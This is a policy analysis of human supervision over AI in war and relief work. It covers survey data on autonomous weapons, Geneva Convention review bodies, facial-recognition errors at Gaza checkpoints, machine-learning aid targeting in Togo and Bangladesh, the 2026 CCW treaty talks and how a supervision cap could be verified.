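If public conscience counts, public opinion matters. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, which the polling company Ipsos conducted online between late January and early March 2026. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control.

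| Country | AI identifies targets for air strikes | AI system destroys enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
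| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The unsupervised weapon was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. People who strongly agreed that machines should never decide on life and death were still, on average, mildly favourable to a machine that does so.

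The wording probably explains part of this. The principle mentions life and death, whereas the example describes a defensive system and "enemy units" and doesn't mention civilians. Jungherr and colleagues expect that ratings of an offensive weapon would have been more closely linked to people's moral objections. For the defensive system, those objections mattered less than general attitudes to AI. An increase of one standard deviation in moral opposition to autonomous weapons went with a rating of the unsupervised system about 0.17 points lower, while an increase of one standard deviation in belief in AI's benefits went with a rating about 0.74 points higher.

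The averages exclude the roughly 12% of participants who rated none of the six uses, mostly because they chose "cannot assess". In France, 28.5% chose it for all six. People with stronger moral objections were more likely to give no rating, so the averages may overstate support a little. The survey covered only internet users in nine countries, not including Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons.

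These figures are good evidence that unease about unsupervised killing is widespread and not confined to campaigners or one region, but they also make it hard to claim that public conscience already forbids every autonomous weapon. A larger majority on either side would not have settled the moral question, since majorities have approved of terrible things in wartime. The Martens clause does not specify whose conscience counts or how to measure it, so opposing lawyers could each cite one of the table's last two columns in court.

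Jungherr and colleagues did not ask which weapon an army should use if two weapons kill the same number of civilians by mistake but only one waits for a person's approval. Researchers could ask this to find out whether people value the human decision for its own sake. They could then describe the unsupervised weapon as gradually safer and see at what point people change their minds.

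## Supervision of AI in aid, detention and evacuation

Software can seriously harm civilians without firing at them. It might remove a family from a food list, match a civilian's face to a wanted man's at a checkpoint, or put an injured person at the back of the queue for an ambulance. But many arguments for supervising weapons depend on death being irreversible, whereas an aid agency can put a family back on a list and an army can release a prisoner.

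| Decision | Worst error | Can anyone undo it? | Cost of delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives aid | A starving family gets nothing | Payments can start later, but lost health may not return | Families go hungry while officials check files |
| Who a person is | Soldiers take a farmer for a wanted man, or a clerk turns away the rightful recipient | Often within minutes, if someone checks in another way | A queue at the checkpoint or food store |
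| Whom to detain or release | An innocent person spends months in custody or suffers abuse there | Release is possible, but the months are gone | A dangerous person may get away, or an innocent one stays locked up |
| Whom to evacuate or treat first | Someone a doctor could have saved dies | Often not | Other patients die waiting |

Waiting for human approval usually protects people when an AI system controls a weapon, but in relief work the wait can leave a family without food. A limit on aid systems therefore makes most sense if software may grant help by itself but only a human may refuse it.

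The sample cap comes close to this, since it lists only harmful actions. But its wording, "cutting a person off" from food, arguably leaves out a family refused on its first application. A better version would cover refusals too.

### Bodies that the Geneva Conventions already require

The Geneva Conventions already leave some of these decisions to a designated body. Under Article 5 of the Third Convention and the later Article 45 of Additional Protocol I, a competent tribunal settles any doubt about whether a captive is a prisoner of war. US Army regulations, for example, provide for a tribunal of three officers.

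The Fourth Convention regulates internment, which is holding civilians for security reasons without a criminal conviction. On a party's own territory, Article 43 entitles an internee to have a court or administrative board reconsider the decision as soon as possible. If the court or board upholds the decision, it must review the case at least twice a year, with a view to a more favourable decision. In occupied territory, Article 78 gives internees a right of appeal, followed by periodic review by a competent body, every six months if possible.

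Under Article 112 of the Third Geneva Convention, Mixed Medical Commissions examine sick and wounded prisoners of war and decide who should go home. Two of the three members come from a neutral country. But the detaining power's doctors can send home a prisoner who is manifestly seriously ill without asking the commission. So in 1949 states already accepted a procedure that requires fewer people to approve a prisoner's return in an obvious case than to refuse a return.

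None of these articles mentions software, and a board may surely use it to translate letters or find missing documents. Software could even help detainees by warning officials that a review is overdue. Relying on a risk score is harder to justify. If the board's members see only the score that the arresting officer saw, they repeat his decision without reconsidering it. With 200 cases in an eight-hour day, they would have less than two and a half minutes for each, which is hardly enough to reconsider anything. Human Rights Watch warns that life-and-death decisions in attacks can become automated in practice while a person still formally makes them, and the same could happen with internment. To avoid this, the board needs the evidence behind the score and the detainee's answer to it.

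A high match score can also keep a case from reaching the tribunal, because Article 5 applies only when there is doubt, and an officer who sees a 97% match may have none. Article 45 reduces this danger by presuming that someone captured after taking part in hostilities is a prisoner of war if he claims to be one. A cap could similarly require human review whenever a detainee disputes a match.

The Geneva rules also leave large gaps. Articles 43 and 78 protect only people who meet the Fourth Convention's narrow definition of protected persons, and none of the articles on tribunals, internment reviews and medical commissions applies automatically in a civil war. No article names a body to decide which families get food. Article 70 of the Protocol requires that children, pregnant women and nursing mothers get priority when relief is distributed, but it gives no right of appeal to a family that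 receives nothing. A cap would therefore add more to the law on aid than to the law on internment.

### A wrong match at a checkpoint

At an aid distribution, biometric software usually compares a person with one record to confirm that she is the registered recipient. At a checkpoint, it may compare each face with everyone on a watch list, which creates many more chances for a mistake. If the software wrongly matched one innocent person in 1,000 to someone on the list, a checkpoint that scanned 100,000 displaced people would wrongly flag about 100 of them.

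Israel has used facial recognition on Palestinians in Gaza. In November 2023, according to the Lieber Institute, the UN's humanitarian office reported that soldiers were ordering displaced Palestinians to show their identity cards and undergo what appeared to be a facial recognition scan. In a New York Times investigation from March 2024, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Israeli intelligence officers, military officials and soldiers said that the military first used the technology to look for hostages and later to find people with ties to Hamas and other armed groups. The system combined software from the Israeli company Corsight with Google Photos. One officer said that it had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants.

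The poet Mosab Abu Toha was trying to leave the area with his family when soldiers detained him at a checkpoint. According to Firstpost, he said they handcuffed, blindfolded and beat him and interrogated him for two days, then released him and called his detention a "mistake". Firstpost also writes that soldiers detained "many civilians" whom the program had wrongly flagged, a stronger claim than the officer's "at times". There appear to be no public figures on how many people the cameras scanned, how many arrests followed or how many of those arrests were mistakes, so nobody outside the Israeli military can calculate an error rate.

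People carried out these arrests, so what the soldier checks matters more than whether he has to approve them. By comparing photographs, he can often notice that the software has confused two faces, but this doesn't help when the software correctly matches someone who should never have been on the list. To catch that mistake, somebody has to check why the person was listed.

A cap can allow for the risk that the flagged person is carrying a bomb. Soldiers could stop him at once based on the match, but they would need a named officer's approval, based on other evidence, to hold him for more than an hour or take him elsewhere. An innocent person would be held for an hour instead of two days.

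In aid, the corresponding error is failing to match a recipient to their record. UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, uses a digital identity platform to verify refugees from Syria who receive cash in Lebanon, according to Biometric Update's *UNRWA’s digital ID platform expands role in refugee aid delivery*. A household gets $45 a month plus $20 for each member, so a family of five would lose $145 if the system failed to recognise it and nobody intervened. The article reports no such case. But refusing the right family may leave five people without food, which is worse than the agency losing $145 by paying the wrong family once, so the agency should accept another proof of identity and resolve the doubt after paying.

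### Software that chose whom to pay in Togo

The best evidence on aid comes from pandemic relief rather than war. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how Togo's government extended a cash programme called Novissi to poor rural areas in 2020. The government had no register of household incomes, so the researchers used estimates based on satellite images to help identify the 100 poorest districts. They then surveyed phone users and trained software to predict how poor each subscriber was from call records, mobile money and other phone data. The programme had enough money for 29% of the people who registered in those districts.

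The software missed 53% of the poorest 29%. The other methods available to Togo's government would have missed between 59% and 78%, and a lottery would have missed about 70%. A well-calibrated means test, which estimates poverty from things like housing and possessions, would have done better, but Togo lacked the household data to run one. In a simulation of a nationwide programme, the means test missed 37%, compared with 50% for the method based on phone data.

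Software can choose aid recipients more accurately than people do. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of identifying poor households in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, where the researchers listed about 106,000 households and a charity paid roughly $300 each to 22,000. Phone data identified poor households more accurately than meetings of 12 to 25 neighbours did, though a means test was more accurate than both. The neighbours were more likely to choose widows and widowers, perhaps because they had a different idea of need. The researchers estimate that phone data would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, mainly those that must screen many people on a small budget.

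The case for human supervision is stronger if the reviewer can collect information the software did not have, since it can't rest on people being better at guessing who is poor. In the nationwide simulation in Togo, a scorecard of ten questions about matters such as schooling and possessions missed 40% of the poorest, compared with 50% for phone data. In Bangladesh, a similar scorecard was only about as accurate as phone data. A reviewer could ask such questions in a short telephone call and combine the answers with the software's estimate.

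War would probably make the phone data less reliable, because people who flee their homes may change their phone habits within days. In Togo, precision fell by 10 to 14% when the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, which nearly cancelled the advantage over choosing aid recipients by district.

### Reviewing only the refusals

Nowak (2026) states in *AllotNet* that software may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". He designed an aid-ranking tool around this rule but has trained it only on an artificial population, so the tool offers no evidence yet of how the rule works in practice.

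Reviewing only the refusals that software proposes can save an agency a lot of staff time. Suppose the agency has a list of 100,000 households, the software proposes to refuse 2,000 of them, and a proper review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing every household would take 25,000 hours, while reviewing only the proposed refusals would take 500. Five people working 40 hours a week could finish those 500 hours in two and a half weeks.

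The saving depends on refusals being rare, but most registrations in Togo were refused. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) reports 171,530 registrations in November and December 2020, of which 49,083 met the criteria. The other 122,447 would have taken about 30,600 hours to review, or nearly four weeks for 200 people. Some of these applicants failed for simpler reasons than a wrong prediction, such as living outside the eligible districts, and a clerk could have reviewed their cases faster.

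Those hours of review might still be worth paying for. Of every 1,000 people in the Togolese evaluation, 290 belonged to the poorest group. The software chose 290 people, but only about 136 of them were from that group. About 154 of the 710 people it refused should therefore have received aid. A reviewer who made no mistakes would find one wrongly refused person roughly every 70 minutes. At an assumed $3 an hour, reviewing all 122,447 cases would cost about $92,000, a little over 2% of the programme's $4 million.

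Money for the aid itself is a harder limit. If an agency can pay only 29% of applicants, a reviewer who accepts one more family must take the money from another. The agency would have to reserve part of the budget for successful reviews, or let reviewers replace families that the software chose wrongly, and those removals would also need review. This problem is growing. Nowak reports that humanitarian aid from the main donor countries fell by 35.8% in 2025. The UN's overview for 2026 lists 239 million people in need, but its most urgent plan covers only 87 million.

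An agency could also avoid the cap by calling refusals something else. A family that software ranks 90,000th on a list has effectively been refused if the money runs out at place 30,000. A workable rule would count everyone who will get nothing in the current round as refused.

### People who never reach the list

No review of refusals helps a family that the software never considered. Aiken and colleagues estimated how many people each step of the Togolese programme let through:

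| Step | Share who got through |
| --- | --- |
| Having a voter card | 83–98% |
| Having access to a phone and SIM card | 50–85% |
| Having used the phone recently enough to get a score | 72–97% |
| Knowing about the programme and trying to register | 35–46% |
| Completing the registration | 72% |
| Being chosen by the software, if among the poorest | 47% |

If these steps were independent, only 4 to 13% of the poorest would have received money, and error-free software would have raised this to just 8 to 27%. The real shares were probably higher, because the same people often fail at several steps, but the software was only one of the obstacles.

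The software could also leave women out even if it treated them the same as men. The researchers found that it did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but their fairness test included only households with phone records. In rural Togo, only 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men.

There are ways to reach people without data. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of such methods, describes a test of phone-based targeting in Afghanistan that used data from a government programme for the very poor. The test, reported in *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), included a simulation that gave aid first to households without phones. This rule is sensible where people without phones are usually poorer, though it would reward anyone who hid a phone.

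Supervision also takes staff time that could go to outreach. In the example of 100,000 households, the 500 hours spent on refusals could instead go to 2,000 registration visits of 15 minutes each. If one refusal in five was wrong, as in Togo, the visits would reach more people in need than supervision would whenever more than a fifth of the unregistered families qualified. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) extends this kind of comparison to spending on wider coverage, better accuracy and the aid itself.

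### What relief agencies' rules require

The ICRC adopted an AI policy for its staff in 2024. Devidal (2024), an ICRC policy adviser, explains that staff should use AI only when it makes a tangible positive difference and effective safeguards are in place. People need a working way to complain and obtain a remedy, and an accessible alternative if they cannot or do not want to rely on AI. Staehelin (2025), in *Adopting a Human-centred Approach to the Development and Use of AI*, adds that humans must always control decisions that affect people's lives, rights and dignity. The current uses he lists mostly carry less risk than choosing whom to feed. They include identifying missing people from photographs of documents and military tags, and testing better delivery routes.

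The *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United Nations System* (2022) generally forbid UN bodies, including relief agencies, to let AI make decisions about life and death or people's fundamental rights. Refusing food to a starving family is surely such a decision. European Union law also requires human oversight of AI that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential assistance, but Nowak notes that this covers a charity only when it acts on an authority's behalf.

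"Control" can mean approving each refusal or only choosing the software's settings. The asymmetric cap would settle which meaning applies to refusals, but it would not help people whom the software cannot score. The ICRC's requirement of an alternative without AI would help them.

Public evidence about recent wartime use is thin and mostly concerns information and logistics:

- In Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), the organisation DFS describes failures and corrections in its own human-supervised system in Myanmar and the Occupied Palestinian Territories.
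- *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026) studies generative AI in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, which are local volunteer relief groups.
- Drop Site News' *Palantir's AI Is Already Playing a Major Role in Tracking Gaza Aid* cites three unnamed diplomatic sources who say that Palantir's software tracks aid convoys in Gaza. Tracking a lorry is a long way from deciding which family may eat.

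Supervising individual decisions also does not address other dangers. Kimery (2026), in *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks*, reports that a UN audit raised privacy and identity concerns as the World Food Programme prepared to renew its contract with Palantir without a settled exit strategy. An army that obtained an aid agency's records could use them to find people, even if humans had properly approved every food parcel.

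The screening criteria can also be wrong. TRT World's *As Israel decides who gets to eat* describes a 2025 plan for the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation to screen aid recipients by unclear security criteria, under Israeli officials and American contractors. The article, from Turkey's state broadcaster, relies heavily on critics of the plan and does not show that AI did any screening. But if a rule unlawfully denied food to certain families, a human who applied it carefully would deny them food, as software would.

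### Whom to treat or evacuate first

Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons justify treating one wounded or sick soldier before another. An army therefore may not program triage software to favour its own troops. In 2022, DARPA announced In the Moment, a programme to develop algorithms for decisions such as triage after mass-casualty attacks.

The asymmetric cap fits triage less easily than food aid, because giving one patient priority delays another. If 60 wounded people arrive together and a medic spends two minutes checking the software's ranking of each, the checks take two hours. Some patients would die during checks that only confirmed the ranking. It would be better to let medics start treating the top-ranked patients immediately and change the order as they learn more, which would put them on the loop. Human approval should still come before anyone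 sets a patient aside as beyond help, because that decision can kill someone who might have lived, and it usually concerns few enough people for a medic to examine each one.

Suppose 1,200 people apply for 300 seats on an evacuation flight that leaves in six hours. Reviewing all 900 proposed refusals at 15 minutes each would take 225 hours, which would require 38 people working until departure. Five reviewers could cover about 120 cases, and they should choose applicants just below the cut-off and those whose records are incomplete. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) studies the related problem of how to combine algorithmic allocation with screening when even a good prediction leaves uncertainty.

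For the other 780, the organisers would have to rely on the ranking or find more reviewers. They could keep a few seats open until shortly before departure for people who appeal against being refused, since an appeal after departure is useless unless there is another flight.

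## What the treaty talks on autonomous weapons have produced

The treaty talks on autonomy in war cover only autonomous weapons, not software that screens food lists or ranks evacuees. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Since 2014 the talks have produced an agreed description of autonomous weapons, an agreed statement that using them requires control and human judgement, and a mandate to develop an international instrument within two years, but no binding rule.

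### Twelve years of talks

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the Convention's parties asked their chairperson in 2013 to convene an informal meeting of experts, which took place in 2014. In 2016 they decided to set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. The principles kept responsibility with humans and allowed human involvement to take various forms and to come at various stages of the weapon's life.

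In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature, so the instrument could be a binding treaty or a political declaration. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, held 30 days of formal meetings and kept revising a single draft, the "rolling text".

Support for turning the draft into a treaty grew quickly. Reaching Critical Will (2025) reported that 42 states declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the Convention. That is 55% of the parties, enough to win a majority vote, but every party has to agree.

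The group's time ran out on Friday 4 September 2026. In den Bosch "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and delegates reached agreement in the early hours of Saturday. The report is officially dated Friday.

### What disappeared from the draft

The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was more specific than the report the group adopted. A paper the ICRC submitted in August describes the July 2026 draft, and the Chair and Human Rights Watch have described the final version.

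| Subject | December 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", with five measures | Human judgement and control, with four measures | Control and human judgement, with some measures |
| Types of target | Only "military objects" | No such limit | Apparently still no such limit |
| Manufacture and transfer | States must refrain if the weapon cannot comply with IHL | Still included | Removed |
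| Predictability | Users should be able to anticipate the weapon's effects | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability required | Those four terms removed, though people must be able to understand the weapon's use and effects |

The term "context-appropriate" was always ambiguous. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* shows that the Chair asked delegations in 2025 whether it meant humans could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. If so, an officer could meet the requirement by choosing where and when to switch the weapon on.

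The adjective seems to have been dropped by September. When the parties met a week later to prepare their November conference, the Chair and the United States both described the requirement as control and human judgement, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial machine-made transcript. Dropping the adjective probably did not make the requirement stricter. Italy told the same meeting that the text lets people exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly, which gives an officer as much latitude as the adjective did.

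The word order in "control and human judgement" may matter too, because "human" arguably modifies only "judgement". A government could then claim that software limits, or the chain of command as a whole, provide the control. The phrase looks like a compromise with the United States, which had rejected the term "human control" in March. During the September session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

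The December draft listed five measures for putting the human role into practice:

- A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- No significant change by the system to its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.
- A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself.
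- A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

These measures resemble the ICRC's limits on area, time and targets. None of them requires anyone to approve or watch a strike. For example, a weapon that disables itself after an hour would satisfy the fourth measure without a supervisor. The sample cap is therefore stricter than both this draft and the weaker report that followed.

The fifth measure, which limited targets to "military objects", mattered most for people on foot. The ICRC takes the term to mean military objectives by nature. A person isn't an object, so a weapon limited to such targets could not have been used to seek out a man carrying a pipe on his shoulder. The restriction had been dropped by July, before the final negotiations began.

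The third measure, on weapons that change their own parameters, was also weakened. After the adoption, France listed limits on such changes among the missing elements that needed more discussion. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. These complaints suggest that some of the July draft's operational detail, which the ICRC had urged states to keep, was removed during the last week.

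The Chair removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because of problems with its wording. The December version required states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with IHL, apart from a few for training and for developing countermeasures. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that on 3 September the Chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He left the subject for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the transfer and diversion of such weapons.

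The loss matters because a state can do harm by supplying a weapon it never uses. Human Rights Watch adds that the final version dropped references to design, development and ethical considerations, and narrowed its scope from international law to IHL. The narrower text would be less useful if these weapons spread to police forces.

Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States wanted flexibility, including on how people exercise judgement.

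### What states gained from the definition

After years of failing to agree, states settled on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. According to the Chair's explanation, the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The group considered definitions based on purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. A drone with an unsupervised attack mode would presumably fall under the definition even if its makers advertised it for reconnaissance. This makes it harder for a government to avoid a future rule by understating what a weapon is for.

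The Chair also recorded that the exception for a "specific group of targets" covers a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A system that picks its own targets from a general class still counts as autonomous. The Department of Defense makes almost the same distinction in its directive.

A future cap could use this definition for its rules on weapons. It would still need another one for software that only recommends targets.

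### How one text carried opposite readings

Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the unofficial United Nations transcript. It also understood every "must" to bind a state only as far as that state's existing obligations go. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it added that accepting the text did not mean accepting its contents as customary law.

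Stop Killer Robots read the same document quite differently. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the document affirmed the need for substantial human control over these weapons, which she called the decisive point, according to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026). She also complained that several states had tried to dilute it.

Both sides can make their case because the text requires control and human judgement for the purpose of complying with the law, and accounts of the text mention no particular moment, person or action. One government may think it can comply by choosing an empty area and a short running time, and conclude that it needs no supervisor. Another may think nobody can comply without seeing the target, and conclude that every strike needs a supervisor. The text isn't binding, so no court will have to choose between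 them.

Türkiye's best-known reservation is a smaller obstacle to the sample cap than it seems, because the cap does not require constant control. A drone could search a valley for two hours with nobody watching and still comply, as long as it waited for approval before attacking a person. Türkiye's claim that the text creates no new standard is a bigger obstacle to a cap, because existing law does not clearly require that approval.

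Russia's position leaves even more to national discretion. At the preparatory meeting, its delegation called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with the law and said that states should decide its specific forms and methods. Under this position, a state could adopt an out-of-the-loop weapon and say that programming it counted as human control.

### The October vote

The UN General Assembly can decide by majority vote, but its resolutions on weapons do not bind states. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The ICRC describes it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026).

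The 163 states are most of the UN's 193 members, but not all of them necessarily want a binding cap. A government can support negotiating "an instrument" while hoping for a declaration. The Assembly's resolutions also leave room for different views of the technology. UN General Assembly resolution 80/57, from the previous year, recognised that new technologies could in certain circumstances help to protect civilians better. Reports from the November conference put support for binding rules at around 100 states, which is probably a better guide to how many might join a treaty.

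### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Convention's parties hold a review conference every five years. Before the seventh, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (an additional treaty attached to the Convention). The ICRC wanted negotiations on a binding instrument in 2027. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations.

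The conference opened on 16 November and was due to end on the 20th, but delegates argued until early on the 21st. They gave the group of experts two years to develop an instrument and to advise the parties on what legal form it should take, with a binding protocol as one option.

Some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate", so the participants settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can only regulate.

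This goes beyond the 2023 mandate, which did not let the group take up the question of legal nature. But states have not promised to accept a binding answer, and any of them can still refuse one.

RTS names the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, adds Israel. *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, says The Guardian reported that Russia had obstructed tougher limits by drawing out the proceedings.

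The opponents explained their reasons most clearly at the preparatory meeting in September. Russia argued that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, and that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce harm. It saw no convincing case for preventive bans or restrictions. The United States stressed unfinished work, such as explaining how existing rules apply and deciding when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It asked for a multi-year mandate, more sessions and perhaps expert subgroups. India, which also wanted more time, warned against stigmatising new technology.

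The American list of open questions is fair, and France, which was willing to negotiate, drew up a similar one. But negotiators routinely settle such questions while writing a treaty. Needing more time justifies a longer negotiation but doesn't explain why the result should stay non-binding. Russia's objection is more fundamental. Its government sees no need for new restrictions, so more expert meetings would not satisfy it.

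Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate and called it a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said it failed to establish the steps needed to adopt new rules.

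Nakamitsu and the campaigners are describing the same compromise. Agreeing to develop an instrument is an achievement for a body that had spent years discussing principles, but it changes nothing yet for someone who may encounter one of these weapons before 2028.

### Why the principle came before the level

The September text would define only part of a cap. It describes the weapons and names a human role, but it does not set a level of supervision for any kind of attack. Since December, states have kept the general requirement, which each could fit to its existing policy, and removed provisions that might have forced some of them to give up a weapon or a sale.

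A defence ministry can endorse the principle of human judgement without knowing which weapons it will buy in ten years, but a requirement that a person approve every strike on a human target would immediately raise questions about jamming, swarms and the number of operators. Supporters of a cap should therefore not assume that agreement on the principle means states are close to agreeing on where to set the cap.

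Negotiators could make the next step easier by starting with what armed forces already do. If armies almost always keep a human able to intervene when they use autonomous defences, a rule requiring this would change little for them. Such a rule would protect fewer people than the sample cap. It would also be hard to agree on, because Russia rejects any additional restriction. But a government would find it awkward to explain refusing to promise what it already does.

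The need for consensus affects the wording long before anyone formally objects. If each of the 128 parties independently had just a 1% chance of rejecting a provision, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 28%. In practice, the objections come from a few well-known states. A chair who wants a report at all has to remove whatever those states will not accept, as in den Bosch did with the paragraph on manufacture.

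Deciding by consensus also has an advantage. The United States and Russia both joined the consensus on a text that requires control and human judgement, so critics can now cite it against them. Both could more easily have ignored a stronger text that only willing states had approved.

### A treaty outside the Convention

Frustrated states have gone outside the CCW before, when they negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Most states joined the ban, but the United States, Russia, China and India stayed out and accepted only the CCW's weaker protocol of 1996.

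The states that already want binding rules could start a similar treaty on autonomous weapons. They could restore the limit on types of target and the paragraph on transfers, and perhaps ban autonomous attacks on people. Their armies would have to comply, and arms manufacturers in those states would lose some customers.

States could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW without first persuading Russia or the United States. Neither country would be bound by that treaty, or by a CCW protocol, unless it consented, so their opposition is about more than their own obligations. A widely accepted ban can stigmatise a weapon, complicate operations with allies and eventually support a claim that customary law forbids the weapon. India's remark about stigma and Türkiye's about customary law reflect these concerns.

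Some of the strongest arguments against a separate treaty come from states that want rules. South Africa called for a clear negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the talks elsewhere, because the Convention brings together states with different security interests and capabilities. South Korea and Japan also want the major powers included. A limit that did not bind Russia, Israel and the United States would not cover many of the armies most likely to use these weapons soon.

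The mine ban also shows how such a treaty can weaken when its members feel threatened. Russia never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. LB.ua reports that Ukraine supported or could accept a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons. Ukraine would probably find it much harder to accept strict limits that did not apply to Russia, especially on drones that must keep working when jammed.

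Panama suggested exploring another route, Article 8 of the Convention, citing a paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore. Under that article, a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol, and the 70 parties that favour negotiations are already a majority. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the Convention, by consensus, so a majority could probably call the conference but not adopt a protocol if other parties objected.

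The better course is probably to use the two years in Geneva while preparing a separate text. Drafting one takes few resources and would show the blocking states that they cannot postpone every rule forever. If the group cannot agree by 2028 on a level of supervision for any class of attack, the willing states should go ahead without the others. Weapons that target people would be the most promising subject, since few armies depend on them yet.

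A separate treaty could also cover targeting software, detention and aid. Its drafters should be careful about adding all of these at once, because governments that would readily give up drones that hunt people may refuse to let a treaty regulate their intelligence databases, and humanitarian agencies could not join because they are not states.

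## How a cap could be checked and enforced

Whether a cap is set by treaty or only by national law, someone would have to check that armies obey it. This is unusually hard because the same drone can be supervised or unsupervised depending on a software setting. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, point out that a drone may already find, track and rank targets by itself and wait only for a "go" signal, so making it fully autonomous could be as simple as changing that setting.

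Inspecting the drone beforehand would not be enough to verify compliance. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject inspections of their software as far too intrusive. Even if they agreed, they could load a different version soon after the inspectors left. He quotes a US commission on AI and national security that called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", though it recommended looking for technical solutions. Such doubts matter in the US Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds vote. Verification was a major issue when the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. Altmann adds that governments have sometimes used verification as a pretext for opposing arms control.

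### What an outsider can see

Some parts of a cap leave traces that an enemy, a journalist or a UN investigator can find:

| Subject of the rule | What an outsider may find | What usually stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of target | The victims, the wreckage and whatever stood at the point of impact | What the software was looking for, unless someone recovers the code |
| Area | Where the strikes landed | The search area the operator set |
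| Duration | The longest flight the battery or fuel allows | The time limit in the software |
| Barriers | Fences and warning signs around a fixed weapon | Whether guards kept civilians out at the time |
| Data link | An antenna, a fibre-optic cable or radio signals | Whether anyone was watching at the other end |
| Human judgement | How many attacks happened at once | Whether the operator thought about the target |

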